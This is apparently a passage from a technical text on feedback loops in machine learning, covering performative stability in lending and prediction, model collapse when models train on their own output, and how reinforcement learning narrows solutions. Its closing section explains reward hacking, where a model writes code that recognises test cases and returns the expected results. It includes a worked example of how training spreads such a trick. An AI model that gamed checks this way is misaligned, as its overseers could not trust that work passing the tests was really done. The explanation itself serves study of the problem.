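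The loss bound for Solomonoff's mixture is also a regret bound. Farina and Perdomo's theorem derives stability from guarantees of this kind, but the result has the same limit as those guarantees, because it compares the learner with alternative predictors only on the data that occurred.

### The cost of each deployment

A learner that needs thousands of rounds may be of little use to a company. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish updating a model's parameters from deploying the new model, since only deployment changes the data. Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year.

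The paper on minimal deployments reduces the number of deployments needed to about d · log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted gap from stability. With d = 10 and ε = 0.001, this is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The basic bound for gradient descent on a convex loss is proportional to 1/ε², which is a million here.

The method resembles binary search. Each deployment reveals the slope of the loss at the deployed model, measured on the data that deployment produced. If the loss is convex, the slope identifies a set of models that can't beat the deployed one on those data, and the search continues among the rest. Once few models remain in the search, the company can calculate offline how often to use each model it has tried. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is small.

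They also show that if sβ/γ is at most one, averaging the parameters of the models in the resulting mixture gives a single stable model. The convexity requirement is a serious restriction because the losses of neural networks are generally not convex in the weights. They construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4.

### Records of accepted cases only

These results assume that the learner can see the outcome of every case, which the lender cannot. In Valdrighi and colleagues' example where every applicant would repay, retraining on accepted applicants alone never reaches the stable model, even though the applicants' behaviour doesn't respond to the model. In that example s is zero, which is the most favourable case for the 2020 theorem.

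Their remedy, which assumes the worst about refused applicants within a plausible range, keeps the error bounded. If one round of retraining adds an error of at most κ, and η = sβ/γ is less than one, the models end up within

κ / (1 − η)

of the stable model. With η = 0.8, a small error in each round can therefore grow to five times its size.

The learner can narrow the plausible range if it knows a limit on how quickly repayment rates can change as applicants' features change. In a lending simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues gave the learner this limit and reduced the average width of the range for refused applicants to 8 percentage points. A lender that uses a fixed cutoff can't determine the limit from its records of accepted applicants. In another test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

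### Which patterns survive

The shop's penalised predictions are inaccurate, but they can still be used to compare products. Hardt uses "stable signal" for the part of an outcome that does not depend on the model, which for the shop is the 10 in 10 + 1.2 × prediction. If a second product has a stable signal of 20 and the same s, its penalised prediction settles at 66.7, twice the first product's. Average sales are 50 and 100, so both predictions are too low, but their ranking and ratio are correct.

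Hardt proves that this happens no matter how strongly predictions affect outcomes, provided that the penalty is large enough and the effect is equally strong for every case. In the shop's example, any false advantage in the starting predictions is multiplied by 0.8 each round, so about 1% of it remains after 20 rounds. But in the policing simulations, the starting counts kept their influence when all records came from patrols. Crimes reported by residents would provide a stable signal there.

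A platform that only needs a ranking can instead rescale its predictions to the same overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches that of the stable signal for any strength of positive feedback, unless the predictions start exactly opposite to that signal. For example, suppose clicks depend 90% on a video's display position and 10% on its quality. Repeated retraining still eventually ranks the videos by quality, although the remaining error may shrink by only about 10% per round.

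These theorems describe a simplified model, and two of their assumptions may fail in practice. One is that predictions affect all cases equally. Suppose one product has a stable signal of 10 and s = 1.2, while another has a signal of 15 and s = 0.9. With the same penalty, their predictions settle at 33.3 and 25, reversing their ranking. Hardt's analysis allows for such differences and confirms that retraining may then fail to preserve the pattern.

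The other assumption, coverage, is that deployment can make some kinds of case much rarer in the data but must not remove them entirely. A platform that stopped showing low-ranked videos would violate this assumption, as the lender does when it refuses everyone without a credit history. The theorem doesn't show that the stable signal measures quality. If customers avoid a product because of a false rumour, their reluctance is part of the stable signal and persists through retraining.

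### Stable but harmful models

A stable prediction may be accurate only because it causes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank charges a higher interest rate if it predicts a risk of default above 50%, and a group of borrowers defaults 30% of the time at the ordinary rate and 90% of the time at the higher one. Predictions of 30% and 90% are both stable. If the bank starts with an estimate of 60%, it charges the higher rate, observes 90% defaults, retrains to predict 90%, and keeps charging the higher rate.

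The harmful model is also performatively optimal. Its 90% prediction has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the 30% prediction, because near-certain default is easier to predict. To rule this model out, the bank needs a loss function that counts defaults as well as prediction errors.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) raise a related objection in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues always assumes that some model is in use, so it cannot define the effect of deploying a model compared with having none. Boeken and colleagues consider a predictor of what would happen without deployment. Under certain conditions, retraining on suitably corrected data returns the same predictor, so the predictor is stable even though it does not minimise the performative loss.

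Defenders of stability can reply that a learner can at least check for it. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that testing whether a model is stable requires only the data from its own deployment. Certifying that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data that its own deployment would produce. Farina and Perdomo add that methods for finding optimal models are scarce and rely on strong assumptions about the distribution map, for example that predictions affect outcomes but not features.

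Like the video platform whose predictions have stopped changing, the shop can't learn s from the data of a single stable model. At a prediction of 33.3, it observes average sales of 50 in every round. It might conclude that it should predict 50, but average sales would then rise to 70. To find s, it would have to vary its prediction. Izzo and colleagues' method, performative gradient descent, uses such variation. It estimates from earlier deployments how the data shift with the model, and accounts for this shift in the next update.

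Deliberate variation has its own drawbacks. Valdrighi and colleagues chose to study stability partly because finding an optimal model requires several deployments and exploration, usually with a simulator. They leave the social harm of deploying worse models to future work. The bank could run a small experiment. If it offered the ordinary rate to 100 randomly chosen borrowers with a predicted default risk of 90%, about 70 would repay instead of 10. Retraining alone would never lead the bank to make this offer, because the 90% prediction already fits all its new records.

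## Models trained on their own output, from 2023

A bank's predictions affect its data by changing what borrowers do, but a language model can affect its data more directly, because the text it writes may end up in a later model's training set. In 2023 researchers began to warn that a series of models trained this way would gradually lose what the first one had learned from people, a process they called model collapse. The feedback is even more direct in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on scored answers it has just produced.

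### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with variance σ² and fit a new bell curve to them. We then draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, throw away the old ones, and repeat.

The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the n numbers from their own mean. That mean differs from the true one by a random error with variance σ²/n, and it always fits the numbers at least as well. The estimate is therefore slightly too small on average:

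E[fitted variance] = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) · σ².

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the expected variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366).

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the starting value. After 100 rounds, a typical run has about 36% of the original variance, but the average across runs stays at 100% because the variance grew in a few of them.

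The centre of the curve also drifts, and in the corrected version its squared distance from the starting point averages σ² after 100 rounds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected squared distance between the fitted and original distributions grows without limit.

A narrower curve has a lower log loss on its own samples, so someone who tested each generation only on generated data would see the loss fall as the curve moved away from the true distribution.

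Collapse is slow when samples are large. If each round uses n numbers and n is large, the expected variance falls to about 37% of its original value after n rounds. With a million numbers per round, that drop would take a million rounds.

### Rare patterns vanish first

Suppose the model is a list of word frequencies. Each generation draws as many words as the original text contained, then counts them to get the next list. If a word appeared once in n words, the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. For a word that appeared ten times, the chance is about 0.005%. Once a word's count is zero, its probability is zero, so it can never return.

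For a word that makes up a small share of the text, Suresh and colleagues derive the approximate chance of surviving k generations:

1 − e^(−λ·g),

where λ is the number of times the word appeared in the original text and g is a number between 1/k and 3/k. In a long text, this gives the following chances.

| Occurrences in the original text | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
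| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | almost certain | almost certain | 86% |

In the end only one word is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original text.

Counting words does not favour short rules, but training each generation on the previous one's output removes the evidence that a learner with a simplicity prior would need to learn exceptions. An exception that appears once in the original data has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. After that, such a learner will prefer the shorter rule without the exception.

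### The alarm

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. They identify chance in sampling as the main cause. The other causes they give are that a model may be unable to represent the data exactly and that training may not find the best fit.

"The Curse of Recursion" (2023) reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. The first generation was fine-tuned on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, and each later generation on text produced by the one before. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 20 to 28 on the original test data. When every generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

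By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have given a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. The models had lost rare but real patterns and added errors of their own. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and it doubled the perplexity compared with the original.

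The theory assumes that models sample text at random, but the models in this experiment used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. That could remove rare text faster than chance alone would.

### Keeping the original data

In the bell curve example, each new data set replaces the old one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) consider it more realistic for data to accumulate. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each generation of models then produced a new data set of the same size. The error on test stories rose from generation to generation when they replaced the old set with the new one, but stayed the same or fell when they added the new set to the existing data.

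An accumulating pool also grows, and this alone might explain the difference. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on sets that grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories must have helped.

The centre of the bell curve shows why. When generated data replace the old data, every round adds the same amount, σ²/n, to the expected squared error. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times that of the first fit. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the pool. It therefore moves the centre by only 1/i of its own random error, which adds σ²/n divided by i². The total is at most

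(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64 · σ²/n,

however many rounds follow. With purely generated sets that grow at the same rate, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches 5.2 after 100 rounds and keeps growing slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind for linear regression.

Keeping all data in the pool also preserves most of the spread. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that if the original set has 100 numbers, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if every later number comes from the model. When new data replace the old each round, 37% remains after 100 rounds.

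Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models that generate images of faces. The models' error kept rising even when new data was added to the old data, though much more slowly than when it replaced the old data. The later images still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. A model can therefore lose less common features even if its average error stays bounded.

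### How much new data is enough?

Accumulation limits the damage, but if no new real data arrive, the errors of the first fit remain. Turgeman and Tirer study a pool that receives a mixture of real and generated data in every round, without labels to tell them apart. This resembles collecting text from the web. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when the following sum has no upper limit:

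Σ (real share of the new batch) · (new batch's share of the pool).

With equal batches, the new batch's share of the pool falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the round. Any fixed share of real data in each batch is enough, even 1%, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The share of real data can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t is enough, but 1/√t falls too fast.

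Hardt, whose theory of stable signals describes what survives retraining, reaches a similar condition for language models. The real text is the stable signal, and the generated text is the model's own influence. He assumes that each model has unlimited data and learns the data's distribution perfectly, so there is no sampling error. A model trained only on its own output would then never change, which makes every model performatively stable. With finite samples, random errors move a model away from where it started.

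Keeping all earlier data protects a model from sampling errors, but Hardt's theorems show that it also makes the model's early errors fade more slowly. Suppose that 10% of each new batch is real data and that the first model has some error. If each generation trains only on the latest batch, about 12% of that error remains after 20 rounds. If the data accumulate, starting from a pool the size of one batch, about 77% remains.

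In the long run, the remaining error in an accumulating pool shrinks roughly as t^(−p), where t is the number of rounds and p is the share of real data in each batch. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds when p is 50%, and about 1,000 times as many when p is 10%. Turgeman and Tirer likewise find that convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated. They conclude that detecting generated text is still worthwhile, although they prove that it isn't strictly necessary.

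Given these results, collapse is unlikely to be inevitable for anyone who keeps old data and adds new data. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) and others have since argued that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. However, Hardt's theorems again assume coverage, and a small share of new text will not help with a subject it never mentions. He also does not test the theorems on trained language models.

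### A repeated random seed

Some language models start repeating themselves within a few generations, which is puzzling if sampling errors build up slowly. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trace one such case to the software that generates the text.

The program, vLLM, gives every token in the vocabulary a random number and picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to random number. A token with a probability of 10% is picked one time in ten on average, but about 91% of the time if its random number happens to be 0.01. A seed is a setting that makes the random numbers reproducible. If all prompts share a seed, every answer uses the same random numbers at the same position, so many unrelated texts contain the same phrase. Fine-tuning makes that phrase more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the random numbers favor the same tokens at the same positions, and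 the phrase spreads further.

Liu and Han had models continue 4,200 short passages, kept 2,100 of the continuations and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They did this three times with each of four ways of setting the seed. The table gives the share of four-word sequences in the output that were unique, which was at least 0.98 at the start.

| Same seed for all prompts | Same seeds in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
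|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| yes | no | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| no | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| no | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the combination of the two produced the rapid loss. The model itself was also damaged. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own random seed again, the damaged StableLM-2-1.6B recovered most of its variety, but 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had become dominant.

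With separate seeds, five of the eight models tested changed only slowly, but three became incoherent within three generations while their scores for variety stayed high, so measuring variety alone can miss this kind of failure. The models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters. The seed also can't explain Shumailov and colleagues' results, because they used beam search, which does not draw random tokens. Still, the experiment shows that a rapid collapse may come from the way the data were generated.

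Other experiments test whether a model's quirks grow when it trains on its own output. The online post *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports that they mostly do not (an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further). Traits did sometimes grow under repeated direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, but ordinary fine-tuning in a similar setup did not reproduce this. Where a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, and one "lucky" model ended up writing only clover and sparkle emojis.

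### Learning only from one's own answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program gives a reward of 1 to correct ones and 0 to the rest, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Even when the set of problems is fixed, the model shapes its own training data, because a method can be rewarded only if the model tries it.

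Suppose the only method that solves a certain problem appears once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a batch of 16 answers contains it is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

In the other 98.4% of batches, all 16 answers receive a reward of zero, so there is no successful answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems may increase the share of a more common method. If this reduces the rare method's share to one in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in a batch falls to 0.16%.

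The effect on test results depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one, and training raises the success rate per attempt from 20% to 80% on the easy problem but lowers it from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 on the hard one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
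| pass@1 | 10% | 40% |
| pass@1,024 | 82% | 55% |

The trained model is four times as good for someone who asks once, but worse for someone who can check 1,024 answers.

### When base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, they compared base models, which have not yet had reinforcement learning, with versions trained by reinforcement learning that other groups had released. The base models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests ranged from school word problems to competition questions.

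The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more on every test when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two models trained by different methods, Oat-Zero and DAPO, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on competition problems but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The models therefore lost rarer solutions as they improved in the way most users would notice.

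With enough attempts, a model could reach a correct number by luck. This is unlikely in programming tasks because a program has to pass all its tests, and Yue and colleagues report the same reversal there. They also found that the base model could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

Yue and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly make existing solutions more likely instead of adding new ones. The evidence for this is good, but it comes from publicly released models and the training methods of the time. One of the programming models, for instance, was trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment could overcome the limit. They contrast their results with those of systems that play Go and Atari games, which did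 discover new strategies through reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did expand the range of problems the learner could solve. The stronger model's answers contain methods that the learner would rarely or never try on its own.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method uses repeated attempts to find problems near or beyond the limit of the model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

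Guidance could help by making a rare method appear often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce it. If guidance raises the method's share of answers from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the chance that a batch of 16 contains it rises from 1.6% to 81%. This supports the view that missing data, rather than reinforcement itself, causes the limit. It does not show that a model can find such methods from its own answers, because the teacher provides the missing data, much as an expert's corrections do in DAgger.

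### Reward hacking

A model can also get a high score from a checker in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results without solving the problem.

Suppose a model initially tries this trick in 1% of its answers, and the trick always passes, while honest attempts pass 5% of the time. In each round, the model trains only on the answers that passed and learns to reproduce their proportions. This multiplies the odds in favour of the trick by 1/0.05 = 20 per round.

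| Round | Odds of trick to honest attempt | Share of answers that use the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 2 | 400 to 99 | 80% |
| 3 | 8,000 to 99 | 99% |

The trick is a shortcut, like the image backgrounds that networks used to classify birds, but here the learner's behaviour adds to the evidence for it. A network trained on a fixed set of photographs can't change how often waterbirds appear on land, whereas the model in the example above produces more and more answers in which the trick succeeds and fewer honest attempts that could improve. The calculation uses only how often each kind of answer occurs and how often it passes, so the trick would spread just as fast if it were longer and more complicated than an honest solution.

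Training can reinforce a trick only after the model tries it. A trick that appears once in 1,000 answers has a 1.6% chance of turning up in a batch of 16, the same as an equally rare correct method. More exploration makes both easier to find, and a checker that tests only the result can't distinguish them, so better exploration makes the quality of the checker more important.

Yue and colleagues measured a mild form of this problem, in which a correct final answer follows from faulty reasoning. They read the correct answers to the hardest school problems that the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The trained model had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 23 of 25 such problems, and the base model for 24 of 25. On harder competition problems, the trained model had one for four out of six, and the base model for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear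 case. A checker that tested only the final answers would have accepted every answer they read. The two models' results are too close, and the samples too small, to show whether training made faulty reasoning more common.
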